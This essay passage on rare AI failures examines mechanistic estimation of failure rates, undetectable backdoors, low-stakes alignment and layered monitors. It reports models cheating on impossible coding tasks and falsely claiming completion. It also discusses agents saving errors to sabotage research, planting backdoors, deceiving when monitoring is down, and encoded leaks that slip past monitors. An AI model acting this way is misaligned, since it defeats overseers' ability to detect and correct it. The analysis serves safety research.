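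ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but it uses the word for methods that never assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose a program takes $n$-bit inputs, and a first analysis suggests that its average output is 0, but it returns 1 on each of 100 test inputs. A statistician would guess that the average is close to 1, but a mechanistic estimator would give $100/2^n$, because the tests show only what the program does on those 100 inputs and are not yet a reason to change the estimate for the rest. If the program really does always return 1, ARC expects that there is an explanation, and that the estimator will give the right answer once it is given that explanation. This strictness is meant for models that might behave well only on tests.

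The centre's main conjecture is the matching sampling principle. Roughly, for any type of network there is a mechanistic estimator that does at least as well as random sampling with the same computing time, if it also receives a suitable explanation of the particular network. Let $M_\theta(c,x)$ be the output of a network with weights $\theta$, where $c$ sets the question and $x$ is a random input. The estimator $\mathbb{G}$ receives the weights, an explanation $\pi$ about as long as the weights, the question $c$ and a tolerance $\varepsilon$. In about the time of $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs of the network, it must achieve

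$$\mathbb{E}_c\big[(\mathbb{G}(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon)-\mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)])^2\big] \;\le\; \varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big].$$

The right-hand side is the squared error of an average over $1/\varepsilon^2$ random runs. ARC includes the question $c$ because otherwise the explanation could contain the answer.

For rare failures, matching random sampling is a low bar, as *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* points out. If the agent leaks once in a million runs, an estimate from 1,000 runs has an expected squared error of about $10^{-9}$. An estimator that always returns zero has a squared error of $10^{-12}$, a thousand times smaller, but is useless to the owner. ARC hopes that an estimator good enough to match sampling on every network would far outperform it on trained networks, which have a lot of structure to exploit, though the principle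 doesn't guarantee this.

The centre's strongest result so far concerns multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks in which every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) consider MLPs with random weights and random Gaussian inputs. Their algorithm estimates the expected output without running any inputs through the network. It starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates, layer by layer, the means, variances and correlations of the activations, then higher-order statistics that measure how far their distribution departs from a Gaussian. Tracking more of these statistics makes the estimate more accurate but takes longer.

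Wu and colleagues proved that for a network of width $n$ and fixed depth, the algorithm reaches a mean squared error of order $\varepsilon^2$ in time proportional to $n/\varepsilon^2$. Sampling takes time proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon^2$, so the algorithm is about $n$ times faster on wide enough networks. The proof assumes polynomial activation functions and a sufficiently small $\varepsilon$. In experiments with a more common activation function and a width of 256, the best versions outperformed sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, the version that tracked the most statistics did worse than sampling.

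They also estimated how often an output exceeds a high threshold. Using about as much computation as 5,695 random runs, the algorithm had a typical error under 30% for events as rare as one in 570,000. It outperformed the other methods they tried down to rates of nearly one in 57 million. At such rates, 5,695 random runs would almost always contain no event.

This shows that the probability of a rare event can be estimated without examples of it. But the networks were untrained, and the accuracy guarantee is an average over random weights. Training selects very unusual weights, as would a search that kept the model with the lowest estimated leak rate. When Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one, the method did slightly worse than ordinary training. They suggest that the estimates may become less accurate once the weights are no longer random.

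### Backdoors that no efficient test finds

There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that anyone can always tell from a finished model's weights whether it is safe. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the hypothetical example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company plants a backdoor that lets it use a secret key to get any application approved by changing a few digits, such as the last digits of the amount.

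One version of the backdoor uses digital signatures and works with any model. The classifier reverses its decision if the altered digits contain a valid signature, which only someone with the key can produce. Even with adversarial search, a tester who can run the classifier but not inspect it would have to forge a signature to find a single input where its output differs from the original's.

An engineer who inspects the weights might notice the part that checks signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore describe a backdoor that stays hidden even from such an inspection, for two simple kinds of model, including networks with one hidden layer. The company runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the algorithm's random numbers. If certain well-studied mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient program can distinguish the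 result from an honestly trained model, even when given the weights, the data and the random numbers.

An efficient program that examines finished networks can't distinguish those with such a backdoor from clean ones. If it never certifies a backdoored network, it must also refuse to certify nearly all the clean networks that the same training method produces. Randomized smoothing avoids this problem by certifying a modified classifier. Goldwasser and colleagues show that adding noise can neutralise a backdoor if the defender knows how large the secret alterations are. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can use larger alterations.

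The result matters for automated research because AI agents write the training code and may choose the random seeds. An agent that wanted to plant a backdoor would therefore have some of the access that the dishonest company has. The result doesn't show that ordinary training produces hidden backdoors. Gradient descent doesn't deliberately hide them, as a malicious cryptographer would, and Shlegeris gave a similar warning about worst-case arguments in general. The construction that stays hidden when the weights are inspected also applies only to very simple models.

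Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the bank could ask for proof that the company ran the training algorithm correctly. Cryptographic methods can produce such a proof, but they require much more computation than the training itself. The proof would also have to cover the random numbers used in training, which the bank could supply. The method suits a fixed training algorithm, so it is a poor fit for an automated search for new ones.

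### Watching the model as it learns

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) draws a similar conclusion from a different part of cryptography. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer learns more from reading the code than from running it. If a network's weights could be scrambled like this, analysing them would be hopeless. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* therefore proposes following all of training and recording each new piece of structure as it enters the weights. These records would become the explanation $\pi$ that the estimator uses. Developers would then train the model to lower its estimated rate of catastrophe.

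In this version of the matching sampling principle, one algorithm trains the network while another observes the training and builds up the explanation. If observing takes as long as training, the developer pays about twice as much as for training alone. ARC considers this extra expense small compared with the benefit of avoiding a catastrophe.

The observer can record things that nobody could work out from the finished model. Suppose a training program tries a million random networks and keeps the one with the most extreme average output. That network may look like any other random network, but an observer who saw the selection knows that it is unusual. Likewise, an observer who watches the company prepare its random numbers would see it insert the backdoor, while one who arrives later would see only a legitimate algorithm running on seemingly ordinary random numbers. In automated research,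 the observer would also have to follow the search, including the methods it tried and rejected, because that selection partly explains the final model's low estimate. A developer who builds on another company's model usually has no such record.

The *Mike's-Eye View*, which does not speak for all of ARC, says that ARC has no complete account of what structure is or how to write it down, and no non-trivial example that it fully understands. It says that continued failure on toy examples would be "a huge red flag". ARC has also spent little time on real input data. It plans to learn the distribution of inputs from samples, since the data has not been optimised to fool anyone, and to keep the analysis of the model mechanistic. It has neglected the question of which behaviour to reward, and nobody there can yet spell out how to detect that a model's output looks good for the wrong reasons.

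Trained networks are the main obstacle. In 2025 ARC reported substantial but incomplete progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where training adjusts only the final layer of weights. In the comments on his 2026 post, Christiano says that ARC can't yet explain even the simplest trained networks to its own standard, and that explaining AlgZoo, a collection of tiny trained networks, would be a huge milestone. One commenter claimed to have computed the exact accuracy of a 432-parameter AlgZoo model from its weights, but had not made the code public.

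Christiano thinks it very likely that everything a network does has a good explanation, but he gives less than even odds that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network. He is betting on both, and gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a good chance of learning that within 6 to 12 months. He presents the approach as a backup in case existing methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and he puts the chance of such a breakdown at 20% to 30%.

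AI agents could reduce these estimators' error on small networks, as they could with the sampling-based estimators. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has launched a public contest to improve its estimators for random networks, and Christiano is hiring someone to automate ARC's research. Agents would get much less feedback on what counts as structure in a trained network, because ARC does not yet have a definition to score their answers against.

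## Which areas of safety research escape the limit

Automated agents need a score that tells them which method is better, and a password leak that happens once in a million runs rarely provides one. Many safety goals are easier targets. An area of research can escape the limit on testing for rare failures in five ways:

- The goal is itself an average. If a model flatters its users less often, that is progress, even if it still flatters some of them.
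- The failures are frequent. When a model fails in one run in ten, a few hundred runs can show whether a fix has made a large difference.
- Researchers can search for the failures. An attack that works counts as a finding, however rarely it would occur in ordinary use.
- A program can check a proof of success, which covers inputs that nobody has tested.
- Single failures are recoverable. If the developer can notice a failure, repair the damage and retrain the model before much more goes wrong, the failure rate only has to be fairly low.

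### Low-stakes alignment

Paul Christiano's *Low-stakes alignment* (2021) makes the idea of recoverable failures precise. A situation is low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much. The system's average behaviour matters instead, over periods much longer than the developer needs to collect new data and retrain it. The developer can then train on the decisions that come up instead of trying to anticipate the difficult ones. When the inputs change, the system may do badly for a while, but retraining corrects it before the losses become large. A difference between test and deployment can make any number of clean test runs uninformative, but it does limited damage when the stakes are low.

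Let $U_t(y)$ be the expected utility if the system outputs $y$ at step $t$ and behaves as an aligned system would from then on. If $y_t$ is the actual output and $y_t^*$ the aligned one, the total loss compared with an aligned system is the sum of the losses from single decisions:

$$\sum_{t}\big[\,U_t(y_t^*)-U_t(y_t)\,\big].$$

The aim is to keep this sum within $O(\rho k\sqrt{T})$ over $T$ decisions, where $\rho$ is the largest loss that one decision can cause and $k$ is the number of steps before new data can influence the system.

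Suppose a bad code change costs the owner of the coding agent at most \$100, and the developer retrains the agent every 100 changes. Ignoring constant factors, the bound is \$10 million for a million changes (\$10 a change) and \$100 million for 100 million changes (\$1 a change). But if a leaked password can cost \$10 million, then $\rho k$, the damage possible before the first retraining, is \$1 billion, and the bound is useless to the owner.

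Gradient descent provably achieves such a bound only for convex problems (roughly, those where the loss has a single valley), and training a neural network is not one. Christiano expects something similar to hold for neural networks, but his argument is heuristic. He also assumes a good objective, and retraining will not remove encoded leaks that the judge misses.

Christiano divides alignment roughly into low stakes and handling catastrophes, and says he does not quite know how to formulate the catastrophes. They include AI systems corrupting their own training or seizing resources before anyone can retrain them. Low stakes don't guarantee safety. He imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps, and AI could still do enormous harm if people couldn't understand those steps.

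The owner can sometimes turn a high-stakes failure into a recoverable one. If the password expires after ten minutes and works only from inside the company's network, most leaks will do little harm, and the developer can train the agent on the leaks it discovers.

It seems too early to consider the low-stakes problem solved by existing techniques, as one later reviewer of Christiano's post did. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* cites developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and, in 29% of samples, GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished. Impossible tasks are an extreme case, but these failures are frequent and the criterion is clear, so they are the kind developers should find easiest to fix.

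### Eight areas compared

The verdicts below are rough, because most areas include some work that escapes the limit and some that does not.

| Area | Ways of escape | Verdict | Main remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy and honesty training | Average goal, frequent failures | Mostly escapes | Judges who prefer flattering answers |
| Scalable oversight | Average goal, recoverable failures | Escapes where stakes are low | Systematic human error, coordinated failures |
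| Interpretability | Average goal, search | Partly escapes | Showing that nothing dangerous remains |
| Dangerous-capability evaluation | Search, frequent successes | Mostly escapes | Showing that a model lacks a capability |
| Robustness to hostile inputs | Search | Partly escapes | Attackers stronger than the testers |
| Detection of deception under rare conditions | Search, if testers can recreate the conditions | Usually does not escape | Unknown or dangerous conditions |
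| Verification | Proof | Escapes for what the proof covers | The specification, the world model and large networks |
| Alignment theory | Proof, for theorems | Escapes, but meets another limit | No clear score |

Sycophancy research is the clearest case of work that escapes the limit. Models flatter users often, a single flattering answer usually does limited harm, and developers want to reduce the average amount of flattery. Sycophancy was one of the ten failures that automated agents reduced in the August 2026 study. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) includes sycophancy among the misalignment evaluations it rates as highly feasible, since many companies already run such tests. Honesty training escapes the limit for the same reasons when it targets common lies. Lies that a model tells only when it has a great deal to gain belong with rare deception.

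Scalable oversight research studies how people can supervise AI systems that outperform them. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue about an answer and a human judge picks the winner. Researchers can score the method by the judge's average accuracy on questions with known answers. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) reports that debate had improved judges' accuracy when the debaters had information that the judge lacked, but not yet when they had little or no such advantage.

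Buhl and colleagues apply the low-stakes idea to an AI company's own research agent. The agent works in an offline data centre for about 12 hours and hands over a research paper. The company then resets the data centre. Debate training is meant to make the agent mostly honest, and continued training is meant to keep its error rate below some limit. The company can accept the remaining errors if sabotaging a paper takes more bad actions than the agent can fit into one session.

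Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions per session and 0.1% of them are bad, which is an average of ten bad actions per session. Suppose also that sabotage requires 50 bad actions in one session. If the errors are independent, this will practically never happen. But an agent that saved its errors for one session in five could commit 50 in that session without changing the average. Buhl and colleagues recognise that the agent might coordinate its remaining errors, and assume that each error does as much harm as it could. Resetting the data centre makes coordination between sessions harder, but they concede that copies of the same system might coordinate without communicating. They do not consider the overall argument strong with current techniques.

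Some work in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, can be scored in ordinary ways. Researchers can measure how well an explanation predicts a model's behaviour, or how many planted flaws a tool helps them find. Using interpretability for assurance is harder, because the developer has to claim that nothing inside the model would cause deception in any untested situation. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) points out that some techniques may fail if dangerous behaviour has no stable representation inside the model. It also warns that training a model to have reassuring internals might teach it to deceive more effectively.

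Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model could, for example, break into a computer network. One confirmed success shows that it can, and the success rates that matter are often high enough to measure. If an attack works once in 100 attempts, evaluators who make 299 attempts have a 95% chance of seeing it succeed, and a criminal who can keep trying will eventually succeed too. An attack that works once in a million attempts is less concerning when each attempt takes hours or risks detection.

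Showing that a model lacks a capability is harder than showing that it has one, because when a model fails a test, the evaluators may have prompted it badly or it may have held back on purpose. A test that has become too easy also cannot show that a capability is missing. Chan and colleagues note that Claude Opus 4.6 had already saturated all of Anthropic's cyber evaluations. Agents can help by searching for better ways to bring out a capability, since a higher success rate is a clear improvement.

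In robustness research, agents can also search for hostile inputs that make a model fail, and developers can train the model on the attacks the agents find. But if the agents find none, that is only weak evidence that a stronger attacker would fail too. How well developers can recover from a successful attack depends on what the attacker gains. Patching a jailbreak is enough if it only made the model swear, but a patch can't take back instructions for making a weapon.

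Verification escapes the limit because a proof checker's result does not depend on how rare a failure is. An automated proof search could therefore help a lot in verifying the small program that logs in to the coding agent's database, because its required property is fairly easy to state. The search could help much less with the neural network, whose required property is harder to state, even if it produced proofs quickly.

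Alignment theory asks what an aligned system would be and what kind of training could produce one. The main obstacle to automating it is evaluating the work, rather than rare failures. A program can check a theorem about the low-stakes bound, but deciding whether low-stakes alignment is a useful problem to work on takes judgement, and agents have no clear score for that. Carlsmith, who calls such work conceptual research, suggests that developers could first automate empirical research, use it to test and improve methods of evaluating research, and then apply those methods to conceptual research.

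Other sciences have corrected poor judgement by testing its consequences. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium through which 19th-century physicists thought light travelled. Physicists abandoned the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. A mistaken theory of alignment could survive just as long, and the decisive evidence against it may come too late if that evidence is the behaviour of a deployed system.

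### Wehner's ratings

In a forecast of which research areas AI will speed up first, Jan Wehner rated the quality of feedback in five safety areas and five capability areas from 1 to 10. Higher scores mean that the criteria for success are clearer and more easily available. The safety areas averaged 3.4 and the capability areas 7.5. The highest-scoring safety area, AI control (preventing harm from models that may be misaligned), scored 4.4, below the lowest-scoring capability area, data generation, at 6.0.

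This difference largely determines his forecast. On his seven factors combined, safety research scores 5.21 and capability research 6.45. If the safety areas had the same average feedback rating as the capability areas, the 1.24-point gap would shrink to about 0.06. The other factors largely cancel out. For example, safety research depends less on computing power, but capability research offers companies more profit.

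The ratings are weak evidence. Wehner skimmed some papers in each area, read reports written by AI research tools, and chose a number. He then asked Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT for ratings and averaged them with his, giving his five-eighths of the weight. He spent about a week on the forecast and asks readers to take it lightly. A four-point gap probably reflects a real difference, but the gap between interpretability at 3.9 and dangerous-capability evaluation at 3.6 could easily be noise.

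A single rating for feedback also combines problems that need different remedies. Alignment theory, which has the lowest rating at 1.4, lacks a clear score. AI control has scores from simulated attacks, but the failures it is meant to prevent may be rare. Wehner's rating for dangerous-capability evaluation looks too low if the question is whether a model can perform a dangerous task, since a success is usually easy to recognise. The rating makes more sense if the question is whether an evaluation would have revealed the capability.

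Wehner recommends giving more safety problems a number to improve, for instance by building models with known flaws and simulating contests between attackers and defenders. This should help where the artificial failures resemble real ones. It would help less with alignment theory, where people first have to agree on what the number should measure.

### Deception as a rare event or a disposition

The verdict on rare deception depends on why the deception is rare. Let $c$ stand for the conditions of a run, such as the task, the tools and any signs of monitoring. The overall rate of deception is then

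$$P(\text{deceives})=\sum_c P(c)\,P(\text{deceives}\mid c).$$

A model could deceive in one run in a million because every run carries the same tiny chance of deception. Or it may have a stable disposition to deceive that shows only under a condition that holds in about one run in a million. In either case, random testing would take about 3 million runs to reveal the deception.

If deception is a random event, testers have no special condition to look for and must rely on more runs or on methods for estimating small rates. But the failures should come one at a time. When one copy of the model deceives its users, thousands of others are behaving normally, and the developer may be able to retrain the model before the next failure.

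If deception is a disposition triggered by a particular condition, testers who can recreate that condition need only a few runs. A model that deceives 90% of the time under the condition has a 99.9% chance of doing so at least once in three tries. Without the condition, testers learn nothing about the disposition, however many runs they do. In deployment, the condition may arise for many copies at once, for instance when the company's monitoring system goes down. A thousand copies might then deceive their users on the same afternoon, which is much harder to recover from than a thousand separate failures over several years.

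Dung and Mai cite a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues which shows that such a disposition can be hard to remove. The researchers trained models to misbehave only when the prompt contained a particular trigger. Standard safety training, including adversarial training, failed to remove the behaviour. But the researchers planted it, so the experiment does not show how often ordinary training produces anything similar.

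Cheating on impossible coding tasks seems to depend on both disposition and chance. Cheating is common on these tasks, but at a rate of 45%, chance still determines which runs contain it. Bowkis and colleagues report that such behaviours seem to get worse as tasks get harder, so testers can raise the difficulty until the failure is frequent enough to study.

Most deception is probably a mixture too, so the main practical question is whether testers can recreate the conditions that make it common. If they can, automated agents can work on it much as they do on sycophancy. Testers can't recreate those conditions if the trigger is a secret phrase that nobody will guess, or a real opportunity to seize power.

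Tests that lack the condition that triggers a hidden disposition also do very little to rule it out. A model that deceives at random in 1% of runs would almost certainly be caught within 1,000 runs. But if there is a 1% chance that the model has a hidden disposition, 1,000 clean runs without the condition leave that chance at about 1%. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) makes a similar distinction for software, between the chance that a program fails on a given occasion and the chance that it contains any fault that could ever make it fail. Evidence about a hidden disposition has to come from elsewhere, such as the model's internals or experience with other models trained in the same way.

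### Layered safeguards

If no single safeguard is reliable enough, a developer can combine several. Suppose the owner of the coding agent has a filter that checks outgoing messages and a monitor that reads the agent's commands, and each misses 1 leak in 100. If their misses are independent, 1 leak in 10,000 gets past both. If they miss exactly the same leaks, such as encoded ones, 1 in 100 still gets through. Partial overlap also weakens the combination. If half of each safeguard's misses are encoded leaks that both miss, and the rest are independent, about 1 leak in 200 gets through.

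Correlation between failures matters more as the number of safety layers grows. Dung and Mai consider ten safety techniques that each have a 0.1 probability of failing. The probability that all ten fail together is one in 10 billion if the failures are independent, but 0.1 if they always coincide.

Separately written versions of a program do not necessarily fail independently, because some inputs are hard for every version. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of a program written separately to the same requirements. They ran each version on a million test inputs, according to Jack Ganssle, a writer on embedded software, and rejected the hypothesis that the versions fail independently at the 99% confidence level. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson,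 1990) reports that the versions were extremely reliable individually, but more than one failed on the same input substantially more often than expected.

The owner can measure each safeguard separately by planting 1,000 leaks and counting the ten or so that it misses. But a leak that gets past both safeguards is again a rare failure. To show that this happens to no more than 1 leak in 10,000, the owner has to plant about 30,000 leaks and see none get past both. Testing three safeguards with a claimed joint miss rate of one in a million would take about 3 million. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* concludes that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability that life-critical software needs.

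The owner can save work by running the monitor only on the 300 or so leaks that get past the filter. If the monitor catches all of them, its miss rate on that group is below 1% with 95% confidence. This test is fair if the planted leaks resemble the agent's own. A deceptive agent might choose leaks that both safeguards miss, while a careless agent has no reason to.

Multiplying failure probabilities is safer when one layer is simple enough that it may never fail. Littlewood and Rushby's example is the British nuclear power station Sizewell B, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The main one has about 100,000 lines of code and was required to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. The backup is much simpler and does not depend on software, so engineers could plausibly argue that its design has no faults. If the main system fails with probability $p_A$ and the backup has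 a design fault with probability $p_B$, the chance that both fail on a given demand is at most $p_A \times p_B$. This holds even if a faulty backup would fail every time the main system does, because whether the backup has a fault does not depend on which demand comes up.

Suppose the owner replaces the monitor with a small program that keeps the password away from the agent, and this program has a 1% chance of being flawed. The chance that an attempted leak gets past both the program and the filter is then at most 1 in 10,000. This figure is an average over the owner's uncertainty about the program. If the program is flawed, up to 1 attempt in 100 could succeed, and running more copies of the agent would not average out that risk, because they would all rely on the same program. The owner's estimates of the two probabilities may also share a mistake, in which case multiplying them gives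 too low a figure.

AI alignment techniques may share many of their weaknesses. Dung and Mai compared seven techniques against seven possible causes of failure. Learning from human ratings, learning from AI ratings, and weak-to-strong training, which developers can easily add to current training, share almost all of their weaknesses. Debate and the editing of a model's internal representations have more complementary weaknesses, though both could fail if a model generalises badly from its alignment training. The comparison is theoretical, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory. It lists possible weaknesses but does not estimate how often two techniques would fail together.

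An automated search could increase the overlap between safeguards' misses if it judged each safeguard only by its own miss rate. Suppose the existing filter misses 1% of leaks. Adding a monitor that misses exactly the same leaks leaves the joint miss rate at 1%. Adding one that misses 10% of leaks, independently of the filter, reduces the joint rate to 0.1%, but the search would rank this monitor lower because its own miss rate is higher. The owner could instead score each new monitor on the leaks that the filter misses. With a few hundred of those, agents could work on improving the monitor's average score, and the owner could keep a separate set of leaks to test the best monitor.
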